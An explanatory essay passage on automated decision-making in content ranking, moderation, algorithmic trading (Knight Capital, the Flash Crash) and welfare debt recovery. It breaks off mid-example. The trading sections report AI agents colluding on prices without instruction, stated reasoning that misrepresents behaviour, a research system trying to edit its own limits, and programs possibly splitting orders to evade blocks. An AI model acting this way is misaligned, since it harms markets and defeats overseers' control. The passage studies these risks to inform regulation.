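A typical ranking system predicts how likely a user is to react to each post in various ways, multiplies each probability by a weight, and adds the results. Suppose the system predicts a 20% chance that Maria will like a photo of her cousin's baby and a 1% chance that she will comment on it. For an angry post about a local election, it predicts 5% and 4%. If likes and comments count equally, the photo scores 0.21 and the angry post 0.09, so the photo comes first. If a comment counts as much as ten likes, the photo scores 0.30 and the angry post 0.45.

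Managers set the goal, such as more comments or more time on the app. Engineers turn the goal into weights, and the software applies them to rank posts. Someone who raises the weight of a comment from one to ten can move an angry post to the top of the feed for everyone with similar habits. If 100 million people open their feeds ten times a day, the software produces a billion orderings a day, too many for people to approve one by one. Managers also have limited control over the results, because they can't foresee which posts a new weight will favour.

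Users can overrule the ranking only in small ways, such as hiding a post or muting an account. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied to online platforms generally since February 2024, gives them somewhat more control. Article 27 requires platforms to explain in their terms and conditions the main criteria their ranking uses and why some count more than others. Article 38 also requires platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU to offer a version of each feed that doesn't rely on profiling, which is the use of personal data to predict what someone will like. A feed that shows the newest posts first would qualify.

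These rules leave the choice of goal with the company. It can disclose that comments matter without publishing the number ten, and Maria keeps the profiled feed unless she finds the other one and switches. The largest platforms must also assess and reduce the risks their systems pose to elections, children and public health. This gives regulators some influence over the goal, but much less than a veto over changes to the weights would.

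*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), a field experiment, tested whether ranking feeds for a different goal would change anything beyond the feed itself. Between July and October 2024, survey companies recruited 9,386 adult social media users, who let a browser extension change what they saw. The researchers combined data on participants' behaviour with several rounds of surveys. They tested five alternative rankings. Four aimed to reduce political polarization, one of them by replacing posts about political or social issues. The fifth added news to increase participants' knowledge of it, although an earlier experiment with a similar design had also found less polarization.

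The researchers named ten main outcomes in advance. The new rankings had statistically significant effects on three of them, reducing polarization and affecting positive experiences and active time on the platform. If the rankings had changed nothing and the ten tests were independent, three or more would still have passed the usual 5% threshold about 1% of the time, so chance is unlikely to explain all three results. The rankings had no significant effects on the other outcomes, which included mental health, political knowledge and support for partisan violence. With a sample this large, a statistically significant change can be too small for any one person to notice. The experiment is good evidence that a ranking's goal affects users' attitudes, but weaker evidence that a better goal would make a country's politics less hostile.

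### What the platform removes

Companies also write most of the rules for removal. In the first half of 2025, 99% of platforms' moderation decisions in the EU enforced their own terms and conditions, and 1% concerned content reported as illegal, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

Software and people then divide the work of applying those rules. At YouTube, software usually flagged suspicious videos and human reviewers judged many of them. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), reviewers cleared millions of flagged videos every quarter.

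In March 2020, YouTube sent many of its human reviewers home because of the pandemic. It let its software remove more videos without human review, accepting that some would be harmless. The alternative was to limit removals to what the remaining reviewers could handle, which would have kept accuracy high but left more harmful videos online. YouTube said it made this choice because responsibility was its top priority. It accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety, and removals in those areas more than tripled.

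| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated after appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Successful appeals | 25% | 50% |
| Appeals per 1,000 removals | 27 | 29 |
| Reinstatements per 1,000 removals | 7 | 14 |

The appeal and reinstatement figures come from Tubefilter (2020), a trade publication on online video. TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* gives 5.6 million removals for the first quarter, which fits better with YouTube's statement that removals more than doubled. The last two rows are also approximate because creators have 30 days to appeal, according to Google's *Transparency Report*, so some second-quarter appeals concern first-quarter removals.

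Creators were about as likely to appeal as before, but about half of appeals succeeded, twice the earlier rate. That rate can't be applied to all 11.4 million removals, because people who appeal tend to believe that they followed the rules, and spammers, whose videos accounted for 3.2 million of the removals, have little reason to appeal. Unnoticed mistakes could far outnumber the 161,000 reinstated videos, since about 97% of removals drew no appeal and reviewers had been clearing millions of flagged videos a quarter. YouTube could have estimated the number of mistakes by having reviewers check a few thousand random removals.

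To limit the damage, YouTube usually didn't issue a strike for a video removed without human review unless it was very confident that the video broke the rules. A creator can lose the whole channel after three strikes. Channel removals stayed at roughly two million, even as video removals nearly doubled. YouTube also added staff to handle appeals. Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) reported that 42% of the removed videos had no views and another 24% had at most ten.

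### Why the reviewers came back

In September 2020, Tubefilter reported that YouTube was bringing back more reviewers. Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, had told the Financial Times that machines "couldn't be as precise as humans".

Most of the evidence suggests that this was a planned exception, though it could also be read as YouTube losing trust in its software. YouTube had warned creators in March that removals might rise. It withheld strikes and prepared for more appeals because it already expected the software to make more mistakes. In August, before the results could have surprised anyone, it described sending returning reviewers to where they would have the most impact.

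YouTube had never trusted the software enough to leave it in charge permanently, so it had less trust to lose. The appeals probably still strengthened the case for bringing people back. If the success rate of appeals had stayed at 25%, YouTube would have had some reason to doubt that it needed as many reviewers as before. The episode supports Engin's claim that authority can move back towards people.

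YouTube's reasoning also resembles the invoice firm's calculation. Missing a video that endangers a child is so harmful that preventing it may justify many wrongful removals. An important difference is that creators suffer most of the harm from those removals, and YouTube decided for them how many to accept. Its precautions, especially the rule on strikes, made that decision more defensible because they left the most severe penalty largely to humans.

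### A 1% error rate on 100 million posts

Even accurate software wrongly removes many posts on a large platform. Suppose users publish 100 million posts and 1% break the rules. If the software catches 95% of the violations and flags 1% of the permitted posts, it flags 950,000 violations and 990,000 permitted posts.

| | Removed | Left up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million violations | 950,000 | 50,000 |
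| 99 million lawful posts | 990,000 | 98,010,000 |

The software makes the right decision on almost 99% of posts, but more than half of its removals are wrong. Lawful posts outnumber violations 99 to 1, so mistakenly removing even a small share of them can produce more wrong removals than correct ones. A program that never removed anything would also be right on 99% of posts, so overall accuracy is as uninformative here as agreement rates were in Utah.

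Human review before removal would prevent many wrongful removals. If a reviewer needs 30 seconds per post and works seven hours a day, checking all 100 million posts would take about 119,000 working days, but checking only the 1.94 million flagged posts would take about 2,300. Suppose the reviewers clear 90% of the flagged lawful posts and confirm 95% of the violations. Wrongful removals then fall from 990,000 to 99,000, while correct removals fall only from 950,000 to 902,500. However, harmful posts would stay up until a reviewer checked them.

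Without that check, the platform has to correct mistakes afterwards, and appeals alone will correct few of them. If 3% of people with a wrongly removed post appeal, and every appeal succeeds, the platform restores 29,700 posts and leaves 960,300 down. Appeals are still necessary for trust because they give individuals a remedy. For that remedy to work, users have to know what the platform removed and why, and a person, rather than the original software, has to review the case. The decision also has to come in time to be useful, such as before the demonstration that a post advertises.

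Random sampling can reveal errors that appeals miss. Checking 1,000 random removals would show the share that were wrong to within about three percentage points. Violations that the software missed are harder to measure because they make up only about one in 2,000 of the posts left up, so a random sample of 1,000 would more likely than not contain none. To measure them, a platform needs either a much larger random sample or a sample weighted toward risky posts, with the estimate adjusted for that weighting.

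Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, stated in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content in a recent quarter. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts "enforcement precision" at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026. Precision normally means the share of removals that are correct, so about one removal in eleven on Facebook was a mistake.

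The two figures are compatible, though they sound very different. If the software in the example wrongly flagged 0.1% of lawful posts instead of 1%, it would wrongly remove 99,000 posts, just under 0.1% of the total. Its precision would be 91%, which is the more useful figure for someone whose post was removed. Users produce hundreds of billions of posts on Meta's platforms each quarter, and 0.1% of even 100 billion is 100 million.

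### Reasons, complaints and outside review

The DSA deals with removal mainly by giving people ways to challenge it. Under Article 17, a platform that restricts a post must give its author a statement of reasons, including the rule it applied and whether it used automation. This requirement also covers demotion, where a platform deliberately shows a post to fewer people because it breaks a rule. A platform doesn't have to explain a low place in its ordinary ranking, so the author may struggle to tell whether the platform has penalised the post or just expects few people to like it.

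Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform for free. The platform can't decide complaints by automation alone, and qualified staff must supervise the decisions. This guarantees staff formal authority over complaints but not effective authority, because a hurried reviewer could accept the software's answer in five seconds. EU data protection law separately limits automated decisions about individuals.

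The European Commission reported in February 2026 that users had appealed 165 million decisions through this route since the rules took effect, and that platforms had reversed almost 50 million of them (30%). Like YouTube's 50%, this is the share of appeals that succeeded, not the share of all moderation decisions that were wrong. Even so, internal complaints correct mistakes on a scale that no court could.

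Users who are still dissatisfied can go to an independent dispute settlement body under Article 21. The user generally pays nothing, and the platform covers the cost. One of the largest of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), about 2,900 of its 10,285 decisions followed a review of the content, and 59% of those went against the platform. In these cases, the centre overturned platforms' decisions more often when they had left a reported post up (63%) than when they had removed one (52%). For posts reported as hate speech and left up, the figure was 70%. These cases show that appeals can also correct the software's failure to remove a post, provided that somebody noticed and reported it.

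The other 7,378 decisions went to the user by default because the platform didn't provide the content. These rulings aren't binding, and one made without reviewing the content gives the platform little reason to reverse its decision. The problem is worst for suspended accounts, where Appeals Centre Europe received more than 5,000 eligible disputes but got the content it needed to decide fewer than 150.

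*State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports how often platforms act on the rulings. Its figures come from User Rights, another dispute body, where Eder and Russo work. TikTok handled nearly 90% of cases in line with User Rights' recommendation, while Meta's platforms did so in about 13%. The same legal right is therefore far more useful to a TikTok user than to an Instagram user. Even a successful appeal can be slow, since Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average.

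The largest platforms must also pay for an independent audit at least once a year. An auditor can test whether complaint handling works as the company describes, which a single user can't do. The Act requires platforms to rotate auditors, as Laux recommends, but an auditor can stay for ten consecutive years.

### Records that don't show who decided

Platforms must send their statements of reasons, without personal data, to the European Commission's public *DSA Transparency Database*. Its running count shows about 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over 180 days, 43% of them for fully automated decisions. The count includes online marketplaces, and unsafe or prohibited products are among the most common violations, so the 43% isn't specific to social media.

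The automation figures for individual social platforms are hard to believe. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined 630 million statements from the eight largest platforms in the second half of 2025. TikTok marked 91% of its decisions as fully automated. X marked almost none, although it reported making nearly all of them on the day the post appeared, which would be implausibly fast for human reviewers. Facebook and Instagram marked none, but described extensive automation in their own transparency reports.

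The same platforms must publish those reports twice a year, now in a common format. The Commission expected the common format to make the two sources easy to compare (European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026)). Trujillo and colleagues compared them for actions platforms took on their own initiative to enforce their own rules. The two columns should match.

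| Platform | Actions in the public database | Actions in the platform's own report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| Instagram | 53.1 million | 55.9 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.8 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| X | None | 20.9 million |

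X's case suggests carelessness more than a wish to hide its moderation, because its own report was among the most complete. Trujillo and colleagues suspect that separate teams prepare the report and the database. Either way, someone who relied on the database would conclude that X never enforces its rules on its own initiative.

The accuracy figures are also hard to use. Facebook reported 100% accuracy for its automated moderation but only 52% recall, the share of violations that the software catches. Both can be true because violations are so rare that the accuracy rounds to 100%. YouTube reported a recall of 0.15% for users' videos, but it probably calculated the figure differently, since a true recall that low would mean that its software misses nearly every violation. The law also requires results for each of the EU's 24 official languages, which would show whether the software works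 worse in Maltese than in English, but only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24.

An outsider often can't tell from the records whether a person or a program made the decision, so they fail the most basic requirement of auditability. The DSA has produced far more information than platforms used to publish, and comparisons like this one are possible only because of it. But regulators will need to correct the records before using them to judge how much authority the software has.

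### Language models take over more reviews

Meta recently narrowed its use of automation, then moved to expand it. In January 2025, it announced steps to allow more speech, and its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes a continuing fall in mistakes to more targeted use of automated systems. In March 2026, Meta announced that it would move to "AI-first enforcement" using more advanced systems. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the new systems rely on large language models and that Meta would use fewer outside moderators.

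According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), an AI system takes over only after it has consistently outperformed existing methods in all of Meta's tests. The company reports that in early tests, one system caught more than twice as much sexual solicitation as human reviewers did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. The new systems also cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, while the old ones covered about 80 languages. Without the new systems, many users might have had only older software that barely understood their language.

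People at Meta still write the rules, evaluate the systems and make the decisions with the most serious consequences, such as final appeals against the loss of an account. Meta doesn't promise that people will also decide appeals about single posts. Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) bars platforms from leaving those appeals to software alone, but it doesn't cover users outside the EU.

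heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), summarising Financial Times reporting, states that language models have already replaced human reviewers for half of all review requests at Meta. The company planned to raise this to 90% for some kinds of content by the end of 2026. In its internal tests, the models made 13% fewer errors than people and found 10% more violations. Some employees complained that Meta was moving too fast and had too few ways to measure the models' performance, and that the models had blocked harmless posts. Meta rejects the criticism.

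If the internal tests are right, the case for human review of every flagged post is weaker than it was at YouTube in 2020, when software was clearly less precise. But software that is more accurate on average can still have temporary spikes in errors, as when a bug briefly more than doubled Meta's wrongful removals in late 2025. Meta has begun using AI to measure how much violating content remains on its platforms. That AI may misclassify the same slang as the AI that enforces the rules, so Meta would still need people to label a random sample independently.

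Meta trained its models partly on decisions that human reviewers had made on appeal, and it will need new decisions from experienced reviewers as slang and scams change. According to heise online, the first people to lose their work are contractors whose agreements Meta doesn't renew. YouTube was able to bring its reviewers back within months because it had only sent them home, but Meta would first have to hire and train new ones.

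## Automated trading: Knight Capital and limits set in advance

A mistaken share trade is harder to undo than the mistaken removal of a post, which a platform can usually reverse. The shares belong to someone else a fraction of a second later, and the new owner may already have sold them. Trading firms still let software place orders without human approval, because prices can change before a person finishes reading a proposed order. People control the software mainly through limits they set in advance.

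### What people decide and what the program decides

People at a trading firm choose the strategy, decide how much money to risk, set limits on the program and judge when to switch it off. The program decides individual orders. Suppose a pension fund wants to sell a million shares today. Its broker picks a program and instructs it to finish by four o'clock and accept no less than $20 a share. The program splits the sale into thousands of small orders and chooses the time, price and exchange for each.

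The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which sets detailed EU rules for such trading, classes this program as an execution algorithm. An investment decision algorithm has more authority because it also chooses what to buy or sell. In its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, considers professional trading without algorithms to be an exception now.

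ESMA counts trading as algorithmic if a computer sets the price, timing or size of an order, even when a trader must authorise the order before it goes out. It doesn't count trading as algorithmic if software only points out an opportunity and no algorithm then carries out the trade. A trader who follows every suggestion from a language model and types in the orders himself could therefore fall outside these rules, although the model has effective authority over what the firm buys.

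### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

In 2012, the American broker Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August, a faulty installation of new software cost it more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) traced the failure step by step in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

The fault was in a program that received customers' orders ("parent" orders) and sent smaller "child" orders to the exchanges until each parent order was filled. An old function in this program, Power Peg, counted the shares already traded so that it would stop once the order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counting step to another part of the program and never tested whether Power Peg still worked without it.

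Seven years later, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting attached to an order) that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight meant to delete Power Peg at the same time. Its technicians installed the new code over several days, but one of them missed the last of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

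On 1 August, between 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent a group of Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and its staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which no longer detected when an order was complete and so kept sending child orders. From 212 customer orders, it produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. The trading also affected other investors, since in 37 of the stocks Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and the price moved by over 10%.

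Knight's $460 million loss over 45 minutes averages about $10 million a minute, so five minutes spent working out what had gone wrong cost about $50 million on average. The cost of any given minute is uncertain because the final loss depended on the prices at which Knight later closed its positions. But those positions grew by almost $150 million a minute, so every delay added to the risk.

### Why nobody stopped it in time

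Knight's managers had the authority to disconnect the program at any time, and senior staff saw a large position building up as soon as the market opened. They couldn't quickly tell where it came from, because it appeared in an account that also held positions from other sources. The monitoring screen didn't show the account's limit, raised no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy.

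The account had a limit of $2 million. At the average rate, Knight would have passed it in less than a second. But the limit wasn't connected to anything that could block an order, so it only helped if someone remembered the figure, noticed the breach and acted.

Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technology team tried to find the problem while the program went on trading. Because the trouble had begun just after an update, the team reasonably guessed that the new code was at fault and removed it from the seven servers where it was working. This started Power Peg on those servers as well and increased the losses. The staff had formal authority to intervene, but the program kept effective authority because they couldn't see what it was doing or predict what their own intervention would do.

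A rule to disconnect first and investigate afterwards would have served them better. Suppose that disconnecting a healthy system for five minutes costs $1 million in lost business, while leaving a faulty one connected costs $50 million. Disconnecting is worthwhile whenever the chance of such a fault is above 2%. Someone who hasn't calculated this beforehand will probably wait until they are much surer that there is a fault.

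Knight had missed earlier chances to find its weaknesses. In October 2011, one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system without asking whether others could send mistaken orders. Its compliance staff had listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but hadn't considered what would happen if the order program malfunctioned. In March 2012, the chief executive signed the legally required annual certificate without noticing that it certified only that Knight had "processes" for complying.

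Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013). The case was the first enforcement action under the SEC's rule on brokers' market access, which the agency had adopted less than two years before the failure.

### The controls that replace approval

That rule, 15c3-5, applies to brokers that can trade directly on an exchange. The SEC's *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010) requires them to maintain controls on the risks of that access. Their systems must block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, and orders that look mistaken because of their price or size or because they repeat earlier ones. Brokers must keep a written description of these controls, review them regularly and have the chief executive certify them every year.

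The EU's rules are more detailed. The table sets out their main controls, followed by trading halts, which exchanges operate.

| Control | Who or what triggers it | Record it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and approval of new software | Someone whom senior managers have chosen authorises its use | What changed, when, who changed it and who approved it |
| Pre-trade limits on price, size and number of messages | The firm's software blocks the order | Counts of how often orders hit each limit, which ESMA expects firms to keep |
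| Limit on repeated use of a strategy | The software disables the strategy until a designated employee restarts it | The same counts |
| Kill function, which cancels all orders not yet carried out | Authorised staff, whom compliance officers must be able to reach at all times | Which algorithm and which trader or client was behind each order |
| Annual self-assessment | The firm's risk managers | A report that internal auditors check and senior managers approve |
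| Trading halt | The exchange's software, when prices move too far | Public prices and volumes, with traders' accounts visible to regulators |

Pre-trade limits would have helped Knight most. It lost about 7% of the $6.65 billion in positions it built up. If a firm-wide limit had stopped it at $100 million, the same percentage would have meant a loss of about $7 million. A kill function would have cancelled only the orders still waiting to be executed, and by the time anyone used it, Knight might already have made a million unwanted trades.

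A limit also has to apply at the right point. Knight checked orders before they reached the faulty program, but had too few checks on the orders the program sent out. ESMA now expects firms to add up the child orders and compare the total with the parent order. If a customer asks for 1,000 shares and the software has already bought 1,000, the next order should be blocked. This comparison would have caught Knight's error almost immediately.

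Another weakness of limits is that people may raise them when they get in the way. ESMA therefore distinguishes "hard blocks", which traders can't override by themselves, from "soft blocks", which warn traders that they are approaching a limit. Traders also shouldn't be able to avoid a hard block by splitting one large order into several small ones. If a firm still wants to submit a blocked order, its risk managers must verify the exception and a designated person must authorise it. Only a few unusual orders are escalated to people in this way, and the software handles the rest.

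The EU also requires alerts within five seconds to both the trader and someone independent of the trader. Knight lost an average of about $850,000 every five seconds. An alert that quick is useful only if the person who gets it is allowed to stop the program before finding out what is wrong.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) examined how ten British trading firms apply the UK version of the EU rules. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls, according to its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025). But at some firms, nobody was clearly responsible for the controls, policies were out of date, or compliance staff knew too little about the algorithms to challenge traders. The FCA used attestations to make sure that two of the firms improved, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

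These findings are mostly encouraging, but they also show the limits of self-assessment. Some firms had left parts of the rules out of their assessments, and Knight had assessed its own controls as satisfactory. Some of the British firms had their work reviewed by external auditors, who often made further recommendations. Such a review seems a sensible precaution for any firm with an interest in finding itself compliant.

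### When programs fail together

A firm's own controls can't protect a market from the combined effect of many firms' programs. Engin's threshold for interacting systems concerns this problem, which appeared in US markets two years before Knight's failure. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, prices collapsed and mostly recovered in little more than half an hour.

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote the official account by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The company used a program set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

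Tying sales to volume makes sense on a normal day, when heavy trading usually means there are plenty of buyers. But volume also rises when short-term traders pass the same contracts among themselves. If volume goes from 10,000 contracts a minute to 30,000, the program raises its sales from 900 to 2,700, even if nobody wants to keep what it sells.

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, were among the first buyers, but such firms avoid holding much for long. As prices fell, long-term investors sold about 34,000 more contracts than other long-term investors bought, while high-frequency traders and slower market makers together never held more than about 6,000. Other programs bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

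By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software then automatically paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds to prevent a chain reaction of stop orders, which investors place in advance to sell if the price falls to a certain level. During the pause, traders could still enter, change or cancel orders. The exchange reopened with an auction that set a single starting price. Prices stabilised, then began to rise.

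A person can hardly work out what is happening in five seconds, but new buy orders apparently had time to arrive, many of them presumably from other programs. People at the exchange had made their decision earlier, when they chose the trigger and the length of the pause. The timing of the recovery is good evidence that the pause helped, though a single recovery isn't proof that the pause caused it. A joint advisory committee later concluded that the pause had worked well but might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

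The pause covered only the futures. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 stocks and funds at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. Many of these trades came from ordinary people's orders. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported that in June the SEC approved a rule that halted a stock on every US exchange for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. US exchanges later replaced this rule with price bands, which block trades outside a moving range and pause trading if the price stays at the edge of that range.

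Researchers still disagree about the cause. The official account starts with the mutual fund's sale. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders didn't significantly change their behaviour as prices fell, but slower market makers did. Of the other researchers they cite, some found warning signs in the flow of orders hours earlier, and others suspect that the usual link between futures and share prices broke down. The data firm Nanex disputed accounts of how the mutual fund's program had traded.

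A British trader, Navinder Sarao, also contributed. He used a program to place large sell orders that he intended to cancel, making it look as if many people wanted to sell. These orders made up 20–29% of all sell orders in the E-mini's order book, according to Hedgeweek. He later admitted adding to the imbalance, and a court ordered him to pay more than $38 million, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016). He cancelled the orders about five minutes before the pause, so they may have weakened the market but weren't there during the last part of the fall.

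These explanations are compatible. A large sale could have hit an already fragile market that Sarao had made more fragile. The mutual fund's program was arguably set up carelessly, since it had no minimum price, but it followed its users' instructions. The high-frequency programs also behaved much as they had on previous days. Testing any of these programs alone would probably not have revealed the danger.

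The exchange's records identify the accounts on both sides of every futures trade, which is far more detail than the public record of content moderation offers. They still didn't settle the dispute, because it is about what would have happened if one of those traders had not traded.

A firm that doesn't understand a sudden fall in prices is wise to use its kill function and withdraw, but if every firm does so, nobody is left to buy. EU rules require each firm to be able to shut down its software without creating disorderly trading. A firm can test its own shutdown, but not what happens when its competitors withdraw at the same time.

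### Programs that learn not to compete

Programs can also harm a market in calm conditions. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes work by Dou and colleagues on trading programs that had private information about an asset's value and learned by trial and error. The programs had no agreement and no way to communicate, but they all learned to react less to their information, which kept their profits above the competitive level. Prices became less informative, and the market became harder for others to trade in.

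Suppose two trading programs detect each morning that a share is worth more than its price. If both buy slowly, each earns $60,000 before the price catches up. If both rush, each earns $40,000. If only one rushes, it earns $90,000 that day, $30,000 more than if it had bought slowly. But if the other program responds by rushing for the next two days, the first earns $20,000 less on each of those days and ends up $10,000 worse off than if both had kept buying slowly. After enough repetitions, both programs may learn to buy slowly.

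Dou and colleagues found that collusion through this kind of threat arises only under certain market conditions. Their other mechanism, "artificial stupidity", works without threats. Programs with the same learning biases can all settle on cautious trading, for instance because each program's first few aggressive trades happened to do badly and it stopped making them. This caution persisted even in efficient markets.

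Earlier pricing programs often needed long training before they colluded, and competitors could exploit them. Language models can start work from written instructions. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains that this difference led Fish and colleagues to test whether language models would collude too. Agents running on GPT-4, now an old model, quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and small changes in the wording of their instructions moved prices up or down. A manager who rewrites an instruction could therefore unintentionally make a program more collusive.

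*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, covers several similar experiments. In one simulated auction, sellers colluded much more when they could message each other and less when a regulator was watching. Another study compared models' stated reasoning with their behavior. The most collusive model's reasoning openly stated a goal of cooperating, but the model whose reasoning best matched its behavior also kept prices above the competitive level. Supervisors therefore can't rely on a program's explanations to find collusion.

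Most of this evidence comes from simulated markets, usually with far fewer participants than a real stock exchange. It shows that programs can collude without being instructed to, but gives little idea of how common this is. *Institutional AI* (2026) reviews earlier research on pricing programs, which found that the stability of high prices depended on timing and on what the programs could observe. An exchange might therefore discourage collusion by changing how often programs can act or what they can observe.

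The controls that would have saved Knight are of little use here. Each order has an ordinary size and price, so no limit stops the program, and the firm is making money, so it has little reason to investigate. Cartel law usually requires an agreement, which these programs don't need. A regulator would have to compare many firms' trading to notice the pattern, and even then it might struggle to prove that competition would have produced different prices.

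### Do fixed limits suit programs that change?

A 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets led ESMA to review firms' pre-trade controls, and it published its non-binding briefing in February 2026. ESMA acknowledges there that the EU's trading rules don't specifically address AI, but recommends applying them to AI. Trading software isn't on the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses, although the list is open to review every year.

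Pre-trade limits carry over well to AI systems, because a maximum order size works the same way whether a fixed formula, a neural network or a language model produced the order. When nobody fully understands a system, limiting what it can do is more dependable than trying to judge why it acts as it does. ESMA asks firms to take account of AI when they set these limits, including when a model only generates the signal on which an older program trades.

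Testing carries over less well, because a test covers only one version of a program. ESMA calls it good practice to consider retesting after a firm retrains a learning system, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Suppose a program's typical order grows by 1% every trading day, and the firm retests after any change of more than 10%. If the firm compares each day's orders only with the previous day's, it will never retest, although orders will be about 12 times as large after 250 days. Comparing them with orders from the last tested version would lead it to retest on the tenth day.

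A maximum order size would eventually stop that drift, but it wouldn't catch a gradual change in how the program reacts to falling prices, which might go unnoticed until prices fell. An annual self-assessment is also slow for a program that retrains every night. Firms could run the same simulated crashes after each retraining and bring in a person when the results differ too much from the tested version's.

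ESMA also infers from the existing rules that trading algorithms should be explainable, and that firms must be able to explain how AI affects their decisions. This standard is hard for a language model to meet, particularly since the collusion experiments suggest that its account of its reasoning may be misleading. It may be more realistic to validate outcomes, as Engin suggests for such systems.

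Where the limits are placed matters more if a program can rewrite its own code. ESMA recommends building hard blocks into the algorithm where possible. The FCA found that many firms put them on an internal server that every order must pass through. The server seems safer for a program that might edit its own limits, as Sakana AI's research system tried to do. A program rewarded for profit might also learn to split a blocked order into small ones, so the server would have to check totals as well as single orders.

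Interaction between programs remains the hardest part to limit in advance. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* warns that agents running the same model may share its errors. If many firms used one language model to read the news, they might all misread the same headline and sell at once, each within its own limits. No firm would see anything wrong with its own program, though an exchange could halt trading after prices had moved.

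Many firms would also rent such a model from another company. ESMA holds a trading firm fully responsible for software it buys, and expects the firm to be able to suspend trading without the supplier's consent. The firm can do that by disconnecting the model. But if the supplier updates the model without telling its customers, the firm may not know that the model making its decisions is no longer the one it tested.

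## Decisions about individuals: Australia's Robodebt and Europe's SCHUFA judgment

Knight Capital bore most of the loss when the software it had installed malfunctioned. When a government agency or a bank lets software make decisions about individuals, they are usually the ones harmed by its mistakes. Authority can also be misplaced when the software works as its designers intended. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme correctly applied an unlawful rule to demand money from hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients. In Germany, a dispute over a refused loan led the EU's Court of Justice to consider who makes the decision when a bank follows a credit score.

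### How Robodebt calculated a debt

People wrote Robodebt's rules, and the system didn't use machine learning. Anyone could have repeated its main calculation by hand, and its errors were easy to predict from the rules. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) contrasts algorithms that people program with those derived from data, which behave far less predictably.

Australian law sets benefits by what a person earns in each fortnight, so someone who loses a job can get help soon afterwards, even if they earned well earlier in the year. The tax office's records were less detailed, because employers reported pay over periods of up to a whole tax year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how Robodebt used these records to check the income people had reported. The system divided a person's income from tax records equally among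 the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported for each one. If the averaged figure was higher, the person had to show that they had reported correctly, or the agency would demand the supposed overpayment back.

Suppose Daniel earns A$26,000 from July to December, the first half of the Australian tax year, and then loses his job. For the next six months he earns nothing, reports this correctly, and receives A$500 a fortnight in benefits. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar he earns above A$100 a fortnight.

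| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
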